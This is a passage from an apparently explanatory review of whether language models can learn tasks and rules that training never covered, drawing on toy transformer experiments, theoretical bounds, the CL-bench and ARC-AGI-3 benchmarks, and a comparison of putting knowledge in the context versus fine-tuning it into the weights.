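*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) works out how much data each kind of predictor needs. Each document has one of $D$ topics, and its words are drawn at random using that topic's frequencies for the $K$ words in the vocabulary. Training uses $N$ documents of $T$ words each.

A specialised predictor stores the frequencies for all $D$ topics and works out which topic the current document has. An in-context predictor ignores the stored topics and counts words in the document so far:

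$$r_t(a)=\frac{C_a+1}{t+K}$$

where $C_a$ is the number of times word $a$ has occurred among the first $t$ words. With a vocabulary of 32 words, if "valve" accounts for three of the first eight, the predictor gives it a probability of 4/40, or 10 per cent, for the next position. The formula works equally well on a topic that training never contained.

The specialised predictor has to learn about $DK$ numbers. Averaged over a document, the error that remains after learning from $N$ documents is approximately

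$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

so it needs many more training words than there are numbers to learn. The in-context predictor belongs to a family with only $K^2$ adjustable numbers, and this doesn't depend on how many topics there are. With 512 topics and 32 words, that means about 16,000 numbers for the specialised predictor and about 1,000 for the in-context one. A one-layer transformer trained on such documents learned in the predicted order. Its error on new topics fell at first, but rose again later as the transformer specialised in the 512 training topics.

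A specialised model can manage with a much shorter context on familiar tasks. The number of words a predictor needs to identify one of $D$ known topics grows with the logarithm of $D$, whereas estimating an unknown topic takes at least about as many words as the vocabulary contains.

These results are hard to reconcile with the regression experiment, where general prediction persisted through the longest training runs. At the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' transformer had seen roughly 2 billion examples of functions with about 260,000 coefficients in total. If the law for topics applied to regression, the transformer should have specialised long before that. However, Cagnetta and Christensen assume a model that is expressive enough and trained well enough to reach the best predictor, which may not be true of the regression transformer. Whether general in-context learning survives unlimited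 training therefore remains an open question, even for toy models.

In the theory, the period of general prediction gets longer as the number of topics grows. This is reassuring for pretraining on the web, which presumably covers an enormous number of topics, but less so for a company that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of documents.

### How far from the training tasks?

In the regression experiment, the new functions came from the same bell curve as the training functions, so the training functions surrounded them. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left a whole region of functions out of training. They treated each linear function as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Training used only points within a certain angle of a "north pole", and the tests included points up to 175 degrees from it, close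 to the south pole.

When training covered less than about 120 degrees, the transformer did well only inside the training region. When training covered more than that, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the south pole. A Bayesian average over the training region couldn't do this, because its estimate can never leave the region. With noisy examples, the transition came at about 135 degrees. The number of layers didn't affect the transition.

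In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a cap of 120 degrees contains about 94 per cent of it. The transformer had therefore trained across nearly the whole space of tasks. The three-dimensional result is more impressive, since the transition again came near 120 degrees and the cap there covers only 75 per cent of the surface. Some generalisation also began with much smaller caps. With a cap of 45 degrees, which is under 1 per cent of the surface in ten dimensions, transformers already beat the best predictor confined to the cap, although they were still far from accurate on the opposite side.

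The researchers then trained 480 models, varying both the angle and the number of training tasks. Models trained on few tasks spread over a wide angle often did badly even on new tasks from the region they had trained on. Models trained on many tasks within a small angle handled new tasks nearby but failed on distant ones. Models did well everywhere only when they had trained on enough tasks spread over a wide enough angle.

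Tasks like writing a refund letter and decoding a fault string have no angle between them, so developers can't check which side of 120 degrees their training set is on. But the difference between the number of examples and their spread should still matter to anyone who builds training sets, because a thousand rewordings of one exercise add many examples and hardly change the spread.

A model that generalises to new functions also doesn't necessarily generalise to other changes. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed on inputs from a different distribution, and other work in which they failed on functions orthogonal to all the training functions. They suspect that too little variety in the training inputs caused the first failure, and they found a noisy transition of the same kind when they increased that variety.

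### Functions of a new kind

So far every new task has been another linear function. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of two families of functions, then tested them on functions between and outside those families.

Transformers did well on functions from the families in their training mixture. One was trained on both linear functions that use all 20 inputs and linear functions that use only two. It had to work out from the examples which kind it was facing, and it did nearly as well on each kind as a transformer trained on that kind alone.

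Another mixture combined straight lines and cosine waves. The transformer could continue either one, but it failed on weighted sums of the two,

$$f(x)=a\,\ell(x)+(1-a)\,s(x)$$

where $\ell$ is a line and $s$ a wave. If one part dominated, the predictions were reasonable. If both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and didn't even follow the examples. Each ingredient was common in training, and adding two functions is about as simple a combination as exists.

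The transformers also failed on extreme functions within a family. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about a hundred of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Predictions stayed good at moderately rare frequencies but broke down at extremely rare ones. These frequencies were still within the support of the training distribution, so this is another case where being in the support did not ensure good predictions.

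Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, examined what transformers do instead of learning the new function. They trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, then tested each on the other two families. With enough examples, each transformer made about the same errors as the best-fitting function from the family it was trained on. Given quadratic data, the linear one in effect fitted a straight line. It also reproduced a known property of linear regression, in which the error rises sharply when there are exactly as many examples as input variables.

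A transformer trained on all three families did about as well on unfamiliar functions as whichever single-family transformer did best. Wang and colleagues also proved a version of this for a mixture of linear tasks. If $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the weights that training gave two tasks, the weights after reading the context satisfy

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,e^{\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w}$$

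The term $\Psi_w$ favours the task that makes smaller errors on the examples, and $\Psi_\mu$ favours the task whose usual inputs look more like the ones in the context. The second term could cause trouble in practice, because messages to Wexcombe look like messages to any other shop, and a model that weighs inputs this way would lean towards the rules other shops follow.

The positive and negative results are compatible. Raventós and colleagues' transformer learned how to fit linear functions, including ones that were not in its training data, but its training did not teach it to fit a wave. Whether a task counts as new therefore depends on how broadly we describe it, and training on a broad family of functions can help with unfamiliar kinds. On four unfamiliar kinds of function, including cubic curves and square roots, the best results always came from training on functions computed by neural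 networks, which can approximate many shapes. A language model has trained on far more varied material than three families of functions, so it is plausible that many requests that look new are new members of a family it can already handle. These experiments can't establish this, however. When Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiments with tokens instead of raw numbers, the model barely learned. They also point out that nobody has a clear definition of a task family in natural language, or of a mixture of two.

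### New labels, new rules and real language models

In Pan and colleagues' experiments with arbitrary labels, models learned to call good reviews "foo", which is evidence that a model can learn from context a task that training never covered. Wang and colleagues built an artificial version of the task to find out where this ability comes from. Each model had to apply a linear rule to an input, find an earlier example with the same result, and copy that example's label. Only the model trained on the widest range of labels could handle labels it had never seen. When a quadratic rule replaced the linear one, all the models failed, even though the correct label was in the context. In this setting, the ability to copy an unfamiliar label came from training and worked only when the underlying rule was familiar.

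They also tested Meta's Llama-3-8B. A random formula gave each word one of ten labels, based on the model's internal representation of the word. After many examples, the model was right about 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. It did much better when the word in the question had appeared earlier with its label. A small transformer trained specially on the same kind of task learned to do it, so the task was possible.

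This test is severe and partly unfair. Nobody could state the rule in words, no user would ask for anything like it, and the model had to answer at once. Wexcombe's fault notation is also new to the model, but its rule takes one sentence to state. A model that reasons before answering could propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence about such cases.

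A second test used more ordinary material. Each demonstration paired a word with its antonym or translation, spelled backwards. Llama could do each step, but it tended to reverse the given word, which is a more common task, without first finding the antonym or translation. Given "hot", it would be more likely to produce "toh" than "dloc".

De Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* provides the most direct evidence about language models. It reports a large set of tests that controlled for memorisation, pretraining, prompt wording and differences between the examples and the test questions. Models did learn from the examples, but their accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks. Accuracy also fell when the test questions came from a different distribution than the examples, especially with prompts that had the model reason step by step. De Wynter concludes that models pick up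 regularities in the prompt, which may not be the rule the examples are meant to convey.

The study tested language models, so its findings don't have to be extrapolated from toy networks, although related tasks may have been in the training data. It also implies that if all of Wexcombe's solved fault codes contain a single letter, a model may learn a shortcut that works only for those codes, such as deleting the second and third characters. The engineers should therefore include codes with no letters and codes with several.

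### Measuring the distance between training and use

Several theoretical results replace the yes-or-no question of support with a matter of degree. The reweighting formula for distribution shift breaks down wherever the training distribution gives a situation zero probability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, prove a bound that doesn't. Let $\mathbb P$ be the distribution of training tasks and $\mathbb Q$ the distribution of tasks in use. Their limit on the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best available predictor, has the form

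$$\text{excess error on }\mathbb Q\;\le\;B\;+\;\text{a term controlled by }\mathbb W_1(\mathbb P,\mathbb Q)$$

where $B$ depends on the amount of training data and the number of examples in the context. $\mathbb W_1$ is a Wasserstein distance, often explained in terms of moving earth. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the amount of earth times how far it has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Two piles that don't overlap at all can still be close together, so a new task near the training tasks need not produce a large error.

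The bound requires that similar contexts lead to similar predictions. It is also only an upper limit, so the error can be small even when the distance is large. Because the distance is an average, it doesn't show whether a few tasks lie far from training. If 99 per cent of tasks match training exactly and 1 per cent lie 100 units away, the distance is 1, the same as if every task had moved by one unit. A developer would find the first case far more worrying if the 1 per cent were refunds. The distance can't be calculated for language models, since that would require knowing both distributions and how to measure the distance between two tasks.

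Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, find that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size. They study linear regression with a simplified form of attention, for which they can calculate the error exactly when the model is large. The covariance matrices $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ describe how much tasks vary in each direction. The error is

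$$e_{\text{ICL}}=e_{\text{scalar}}+\langle C_{\text{test}},\mathcal K\rangle$$

The first term doesn't depend on the directions of the test tasks. The second measures misalignment, and $\mathcal K$ depends on the training tasks, their number, the noise and the context length. A simpler measure, meant for intuition, compares $C_{\text{test}}$ with the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$. Suppose training tasks have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. On the simpler measure, test tasks that vary only in the second direction are 16 times as misaligned as test tasks that vary by the same amount only in the first.

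Adding training tasks lowers the error if test tasks vary in the same directions as training tasks, but can raise it if test tasks vary mainly in directions where training tasks hardly varied. This is probably because a model with more training tasks learns more precisely which directions are usually unimportant, and then discounts evidence about them. Letey and colleagues also show that training on exactly the distribution that the model will meet isn't always best. They report that their measure also predicts the errors of ordinary transformers on regression. The benefit of more diverse data therefore depends on whether the added tasks vary in the ways that users' tasks vary.

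Azizian and Hasan analysed one way to prepare a model for unusual tasks, which is to include more of them in training. For example, suppose that a task has a single coefficient, which training draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Drawing it instead from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, makes a coefficient near 5 about 2,800 times as likely. A model trained on the heavy-tailed mix therefore needs far less evidence from the context to infer such an extreme task.

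The drawback appears in the theorem's bound on the gap between the error on training tasks and the error on new ones. In the favourable case, the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, $N$, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. But this case applies only at failure probabilities of at least $Ne^{-q}$, where $q$ measures how light the tails are. With 10,000 training tasks and $q=20$, it applies at failure probabilities as low as 0.00002. With $q=10$, it doesn't apply at any failure probability that the theorem allows. The gap can also grow when the items in a sequence depend strongly on one another, as words in a document do. A developer with very large amounts of data can tolerate more unusual tasks than a company fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but the theory doesn't specify the right proportion for either.

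### Unfamiliar instructions and tasks made of familiar parts

All these experiments present a task through solved examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) urges researchers to study other ways of presenting a task as well. Most users write an instruction, which may be unfamiliar to the model. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "please reply". The word "revert" is common in training data, but in programming text it means "undo", and training may never have paired it with the task of replying.

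On a strict Bayesian calculation, an instruction that never occurs with a task rules that task out, whatever the examples suggest. Tong and colleagues assume that a model instead gives the unfamiliar instruction a finite penalty, because it represents the instruction as a point in a continuous space where familiar instructions lie nearby. Examples can then outweigh the penalty. With $N$ examples, their bound on the model's error has the form

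$$\beta e^{-\alpha N}+\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how clearly the examples separate the right task from its closest rival. The first term shrinks quickly as examples accumulate. The second is the difference between the real model and the idealised one in the theory. For an unfamiliar instruction it stays small only under further conditions, which nobody has verified for a commercial model.

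Suppose that "revert" favours the wrong task by 100 to 1, and that each example favours the right one by 3 to 1. After four examples the wrong task is still slightly ahead. After five the right task leads by 2.4 to 1, and after ten by about 590 to 1. Repeating the same instruction beside every example doesn't change these odds, because the repetitions add no information. But if every example has its own odd label, as when a company collects examples from several departments, and each label favours the wrong task by 4 to 1, then each added example makes the wrong task more likely on balance, and no number of examples will help. Wexcombe would therefore do better to use one private term consistently than to mix five, even if that term is strange.

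Tasks outside the support are harder, because the Bayesian average can never select them. Tong and colleagues' answer is to avoid selecting the complete task at all, and to carry out a plan whose individual steps are familiar tasks. An error at one step can grow as later steps build on it. A standard way of bounding the final error is

$$\text{final error}\;\le\;\sum_{k} e_k\prod_{j>k}L_j$$

where $e_k$ is the error introduced at step $k$ and $L_j$ is the most that step $j$ can magnify an error in its input.

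To decode a longer Wexcombe fault code, 3A58K1M2, the model deletes 3A, then 8K, then 1M, which leaves 52, and looks up part 52 in the manual. Training data surely include examples of deleting characters and looking things up in tables, even though nobody outside Wexcombe has decoded such a string. If each of the four steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole procedure succeeds 96 per cent of the time. If a badly scanned table reduces the last step's success rate to 70 per cent, the overall rate falls to 68 per cent, and improving the other steps would hardly help.

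This is the most plausible way a deployed model could do something that training never covered. It doesn't conflict with the failures on mixed functions, because those transformers had to produce a combined answer in one step, without writing down intermediate results. But Tong and colleagues analyse how well a model carries out a plan it already has, not how it finds one. Wexcombe's engineers would supply most of the plan by writing the deletion rule into the instructions. If they supplied only a dozen solved codes, the model would have to discover the steps itself, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

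## How well do current models apply rules they have never seen?

Researchers have to test a commercial model directly to find out how it handles a returns policy or a fault notation it has never seen, because toy experiments can't show this. Since researchers can't inspect the model's training data, they build tests from material that is almost certainly not in it.

### Making sure the material is new

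A test writer can invent the material, alter something familiar, or choose something so recent or obscure that training can hardly have covered it.

The easiest way to test a model on a new rule is to alter a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed an assumption in each of 11 kinds of task. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic, but 82 in base 9, which has no digit 9. Models such as GPT-4 managed some of the altered tasks, but did consistently worse than on the usual versions. These tests don't show why a model fails, because it has to learn the new rule and also avoid using the old one. If it answers 81, it may have misunderstood base 9, or it may have understood but used base 10 anyway. Later models probably revert to the old rule less often, as McCoy and colleagues' results for o1-preview suggest.

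Obscure material mostly avoids that conflict. Kalamang, a language spoken in eastern Indonesia, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its short runs of characters matched those in a reference translation. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the grammar in its context window, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content.

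*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested a grammar book's explanations separately from its translated example sentences, and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. This disputed an earlier result that seemed to show a model had learned the rules of a language from a description of them. An ordinary translation model did about as well after fine-tuning. A good score on new material therefore doesn't show which part of the material the model used. The finding also gives Wexcombe a reason to put solved fault codes in the context window as well as the rule.

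Inventing the test material is the best way to prevent a model from answering from memory, but invented material is only partly new. A fictional country's legal code still has statutes, courts and precedents, so, like the new linear functions in the toy experiments, it is a new example of a familiar type.

Whatever the method, the test needs a control in which the model attempts the same tasks without the context. If the model still succeeds, the test isn't measuring what it learned from the context.

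### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University used all three methods in CL-bench (February 2026). Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the laws and precedents of a fictional country, the manual of a new product, or a table of experimental data. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of work. About half of the 1,899 tasks build on earlier tasks in the same conversation. The input contains everything a model needs and averages about 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 65,000.

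The experts also wrote 31,607 rubrics, an average of 16.6 per task. Each rubric is a yes-or-no requirement, and another language model, GPT-5.1, checks whether the answer meets it. An answer solves the task only if it meets every requirement; otherwise it scores zero.

As a control, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 per cent of them. With the contexts, it solved 23.7 per cent of the full set, the best result of the ten models tested, which averaged 17.2 per cent. So the answers clearly depend on the context. The control is weaker evidence that the rules are new, because the strict scoring would hide a good deal of prior knowledge. A model that passed 70 per cent of rubrics without the context would still solve well under 1 per cent of tasks if its failures were random. The share of rubrics passed without the context would be a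 better check of whether the rules are new.

Later models may also have trained on these tasks, because Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench*, a code repository, links to the complete dataset, including the rubrics, on a public website. A high score from a later model would therefore be little evidence that it can apply rules it has never seen, unless somebody repeated the control.

The four categories of context differ in what the model has to do. The last column is the average of the ten models' published scores.

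| Category | Example | GPT-5.1 | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Deciding a case under fictional law | 25.3% | 18% |
| Rule systems | Playing a new game, or programming in a new language | 23.7% | 17% |
| Procedures | Finding a fault with a product manual | 23.8% | 19% |
| Discovery and simulation | Finding the law behind experimental data | 18.1% | 12% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at working out a rule from data than at applying one stated in the context. The toy experiments would lead us to expect this, but the tasks that require working out a rule also have the longest contexts on average, which could explain part of the difference. Scores within this category vary widely. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks with experimental data, well above its overall average, and only 16.8 per cent of those with observational data.

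How the context presents a rule seems to matter as much as the subject. All ten models solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, where the context resembles a reference manual and the model has to find and apply the right provision. They did much worse on legal advice, where they had to weigh the evidence in a messy case. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower there. Most models solved less than 15 per cent of the tasks on invented mathematics.

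Invented programming languages are among the rule systems, and they are a good test of whether a model can apply new rules because nobody has written programs in them outside the test. Sun and colleagues invented a language for their factory puzzles for the same reason. Obscure real languages are a weaker test because the web contains at least a few programs that a model could have learned from.

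### Why the answers fail

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error. An answer can contain more than one type, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Error | GPT-5.1 | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored something in the context | 55.3% | 55–66% |
| Used the context wrongly | 61.5% | 60–66% |
| Broke a formatting rule | 35.3% | 33–46% |
| Refused to answer | 1.4% | 0.3–3.3% |

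Models with higher scores ignored the context less often, but they misused it about as often as the rest. DeepSeek V3.2, which came last overall, had the lowest rate of misuse and one of the highest rates of ignoring the context. A model can't misuse a passage it has overlooked, so stronger models may have more chances to misuse the context.

Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Context length made a bigger difference. Most models solved 25 to 35 per cent of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens but only 5 to 10 per cent of those with contexts over 32,000, although GPT-5.1 solved 16.2 per cent of the longer ones.

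Two related tests suggest that a longer context does not by itself make a task much harder. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same group, uses contexts from everyday life and found no strong link between their length and the share of tasks solved. In *CLBench-V*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured almost no correlation between length and score for one model they analysed, and only a weak one for another. Longer contexts in CL-bench probably also contain more rules to find and combine, which may be part of the reason those tasks are harder.

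### What does 23.7 per cent mean?

Because a single failed rubric fails the whole task, the headline score is hard to interpret. Suppose that a model passes each rubric with probability $p$, and that passing one makes it no likelier to pass another. Its chance of solving a task with $n$ rubrics is then

$$\Pr(\text{solved})=p^{\,n}$$

With $n=16.6$, the results are as follows.

| Rubrics passed | Tasks solved |
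|---|---|
| 76% | 1% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 43% |
| 99% | 85% |

On this calculation, a model that met nine requirements in ten would score only 17 per cent, about the ten models' average. We might conclude from this that the models had learned nearly everything in the contexts.

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort passed 76.01 per cent of the rubrics and solved 22.55 per cent of the tasks. If failures on different rubrics were independent, it would have solved only about 1 per cent of the tasks. Its failures must therefore cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. We should expect this, because a model that misreads a central rule will fail every rubric that depends on it.

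The figures Zhong and colleagues report don't support their description of most failures as near-misses. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one rubric in each of 281 tasks, about a fifth of the tasks it failed. It passed every rubric in 22.55 per cent of tasks, and allowing one miss per task would have raised this score to about 37 per cent. It passed an average of 71.87 per cent of the rubrics across all tasks, which implies an average of about 64 per cent in the tasks it failed. A typical failed answer therefore got much of the task right but broke several requirements.

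A pass rate of 76 per cent also doesn't mean that the model learned 76 per cent of what was new, because some rubrics concern tone or structure, and a good writer could satisfy those without learning anything from the context. The requirements also differ in importance. In one task, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed because it didn't explain its assumption about the field's direction or state the units of the position data. In another, a user demanded an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told Gemini 3 Pro to use a nonexistent function to skip the safety checks. The model rightly refused, but its alternative plan left out the documented function for requesting airspace and didn't specify the drone or the destination. Both answers scored zero, although only the second could have led to an illegal flight.

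Whether strict scoring makes sense depends on the job. If Wexcombe's payment system rejects any refund without an order number, a reply that omits the number leaves the customer without her money, even if everything else is right. But she won't notice if the reply only lacks a closing line that the style guide requires.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. *PEEK* (2026) tests software that helps agents work repeatedly with the same documents. One of the methods it compares raised the solving rate, the headline measure on CL-bench, by 6 per cent, while rubric accuracy fell by 1 per cent.

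There is also some doubt about the grading. Human annotators who checked 100 answers agreed with GPT-5.1's grading more than 90 per cent of the time, and so did two other models used as judges. But the average model solves only 17 per cent of tasks, so a judge that failed every answer would be right more than 80 per cent of the time. Because so few answers are correct, wrongly failing even a modest number of them would noticeably lower the scores.

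The most important thing missing from CL-bench is a human baseline. Dou and colleagues have none because the experts who wrote the material can't be impartial subjects and other people may lack the background to follow it. A careful professional, given an afternoon, might satisfy every rubric in 90 per cent of the tasks or in 40 per cent. Without that figure, CL-bench can be used to rank models but not to measure how far they fall short of people.

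### Finding a rule and obeying it

To find where the models go wrong, Zhong and colleagues divided the rubrics into two groups. A content rubric checks what the answer claims, for example that a refund is due. A specification rubric checks whether the answer follows a local convention, for example that every refund message must begin with the case number. Specification rubrics made up 55.4 per cent, content rubrics made up 22.6 per cent, and the rest were unclear. Almost all the specifications could be traced to the context, but only 23.3 per cent could be inferred from the user's request, so a model that searches the context only for the answer to the request will miss many of them.

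They conclude that such conventions are the main bottleneck, because 75.3 per cent of the rubrics that GPT-5.1 missed in the 281 near-misses were specifications. But that share is high chiefly because specifications make up about 71 per cent of the rubrics they could classify. Over the whole test, GPT-5.1 passed 76.7 per cent of the specifications and 73.4 per cent of the content rubrics, so it was slightly better at following conventions than at getting the content right.

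Their experiment with a remedy is more informative. The method has four steps, all carried out by the same model.

1. The model reads the context and the task, and lists the requirements that the answer must meet.
2. It writes an answer with that list in front of it.
3. It checks the answer against each item on the list.
4. It repairs whatever failed the check.

| Model | Tasks solved directly | Tasks solved with the list | Rubrics passed directly | Rubrics passed with the list |
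|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% | 76.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1% | 22.3% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.1% | 19.4% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

Most of the gain seems to come from the list itself. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a list from a different task before it answered, its score dropped to 19.8 per cent. Taking a majority vote over several answers used slightly more computation than the full method and reached only 24.1 per cent. Part of the gain, though, comes from the method's ten demonstrations from other tasks, without which the score was 26.7 per cent. These show the model what kind of requirement tends to appear, so it was learning what the examiners usually look for as well as learning from the context.

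The study also compared twelve existing methods, most of which search the context for relevant passages or have the model criticise its own work. None beat the plain approach by a full point. The methods seem to have been run on only a sample of the tasks, because all twelve scores for discovery and simulation are exact multiples of one thirty-third, although that category has 199 tasks. The overall scores would fit a sample of 300 tasks, and in a sample of that size differences of a few points can easily be chance.

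In 83 per cent of the rubrics that GPT-5.1 still failed with the full method, the model's own list had covered the requirement. The model had written down the rule and checked its answer against it, but the final answer still broke the rule. The figure includes list items that matched a requirement only in part, and an answer can easily satisfy a vague item without meeting the requirement. Even so, finding the rules seems to be the smaller part of the remaining problem.

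These findings suggest that Wexcombe's assistant should list what the returns policy requires before it writes a reply, at least in difficult cases. Using the full method for every reply would generate almost five times as many tokens. The findings also suggest having the payments system enforce the £150 refund limit rather than relying on the model to obey it, however clearly the policy states it.

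### Newer scores and related tests

The published scores on CL-bench have moved little since February. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), from October, still gives 28.1 per cent as the best reported result, achieved by GPT-5.1 with Zhong and colleagues' method. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench*, a page on a site that compares model prices, lists 23.8 per cent for Tencent's Hy3 and 20.5 per cent for MiniMax M3. These figures are second-hand, and Tencent helped to write the test. None of these scores comes from a model of GPT-6 Astra's generation. We can't assume that newer models do better, since GPT-5.2 scored 18.1 per cent, well below GPT-5.1. But results from late 2025 models are a poor basis for judging those of October 2026.

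*CL-bench Life* replaces manuals and legal codes with material such as group chats, personal notes and workout logs. It has 405 tasks, each with about 13 rubrics. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3 per cent, and the average of ten models was 13.8 per cent. In one example, the model has to work out from a long chat when and where a book club will meet, after the members have changed their minds several times. Few of the rules are strange, but the tasks are difficult because the model must track scattered and contradictory information. In group chats, models often confused the participants. This may be the more relevant test for a firm like Wexcombe, since its customers' messages are more like a group chat than a legal code.

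CLBench-V, by Wei and colleagues, extends the idea to images. It tests six models on 3,443 items at three levels: finding evidence in the context, applying new facts from it, and learning new knowledge. The best overall score was 0.2847 out of 1, from the open model InternVL3.5-30B-A3B.

Only the last level is about new rules, and most of its 677 items test something else. In 581 of them, the model reads a medical paper with everything from the results onwards removed and has to predict the findings, which depends more on scientific judgement than on learning a rule from the context. The other 96 items come from CL-bench, with the tables turned into images. Four of the six models solved none of these, GPT-5.4 solved one, and Qwen3.6-27B solved nine. Qwen3.6-27B was also the main judge, so it may have graded its own answers generously.

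The rest of the results need caution too, and Wei and colleagues call them preliminary. The largest component is 1,063 multiple-choice questions, on which five of the six models scored between 9 and 16 per cent. Random guessing would score higher if the questions have six options or fewer, so the scoring program may have failed to recognise many of the answers. InternVL scored 48 per cent on the same questions, which largely explains its overall lead.

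All of these tests score each task separately. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, despite its similar name, measures whether a system improves over a sequence of related tasks.

### Rules that a model must discover by acting

In CL-bench, the context contains the rules, or at least data from which the model can work them out. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.50 per cent, according to the revised edition of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

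That result lasted only a few months. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16 per cent in July. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for Astra from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the test saturated based on the second figure. The foundation treats the first as the fair comparison with other models.

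The weights were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the 37-point gap. The harness determines what the model can still read on its two-hundredth move. Suppose the model discovers on its twelfth move that blue tiles are deadly. If the harness later drops that part of the record, or has the model write a summary that omits it, the model has to learn this again and may lose the game doing so. Nearly all of Astra's shortfall disappeared with better context management. This suggests that the model's main weakness on the Standard harness was probably retaining what it had learned, rather than working out the rules.

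This also casts some doubt on the earlier scores. Claude Opus 4.6 might have scored more than 0.50 per cent with a harness designed around its strengths, though it seems very unlikely that this would have closed most of the gap. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is the more reliable measure of progress.

Of Astra's two scores, the one from the Standard harness is better for comparing models, since using the same harness removes one difference between them. What a finished product can do depends on both the model and the harness it runs in, so neither score can replace testing Wexcombe's assistant in its own harness, with its own rules and tools. The games also give quick feedback on every guess, whereas a support assistant that misreads the returns policy may get no feedback until the customer complains.

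## Should new knowledge go into the context or into the weights?

When Wexcombe releases a new coffee machine, it can put the manual in its assistant's context window or fine-tune the model on the manual. The model gets the same sentences either way, but the two methods differ in cost and in what the model can do with those sentences afterwards.

### The same facts by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on the same material. To make sure pretraining hadn't covered the facts, they took a real structure of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with invented words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and "warm-blooded" became "rony". They produced 2,200 short articles containing every fact the test questions needed.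 Two smaller datasets held invented comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and pairs of premises for a logical deduction. Another dataset, from earlier work, described fictional celebrities.

The researchers either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents or put the documents in its context, and then scored it on multiple-choice questions that tested whether it could use a fact in a new form. A reversal turns "gruds are a type of abmes" into "abmes include gruds". A deduction combines "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" to conclude that "gruds are rony".

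The gap was widest for the celebrities. In training, some names always came before their descriptions, as with Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the description and offered four names. The model nearly always chose the right name when the documents were in its context, but almost never did after fine-tuning, although guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in other training examples. This preference partly explains the near-zero score, which therefore exaggerates how little the model learned.

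A reasoner who obeyed the rules of probability would get the reversal for free, because

$$p(\text{name}\mid\text{description})=\frac{p(\text{description}\mid\text{name})\,p(\text{name})}{p(\text{description})}$$

By Bayes' rule, learning that the description is likely after the name should also make the name more likely given the description. But fine-tuning only adjusts the weights to make the description likely after the name, and nothing forces the network to predict the name from the description as well. When the sentence is in the context, the model can find the description there and read the name beside it.

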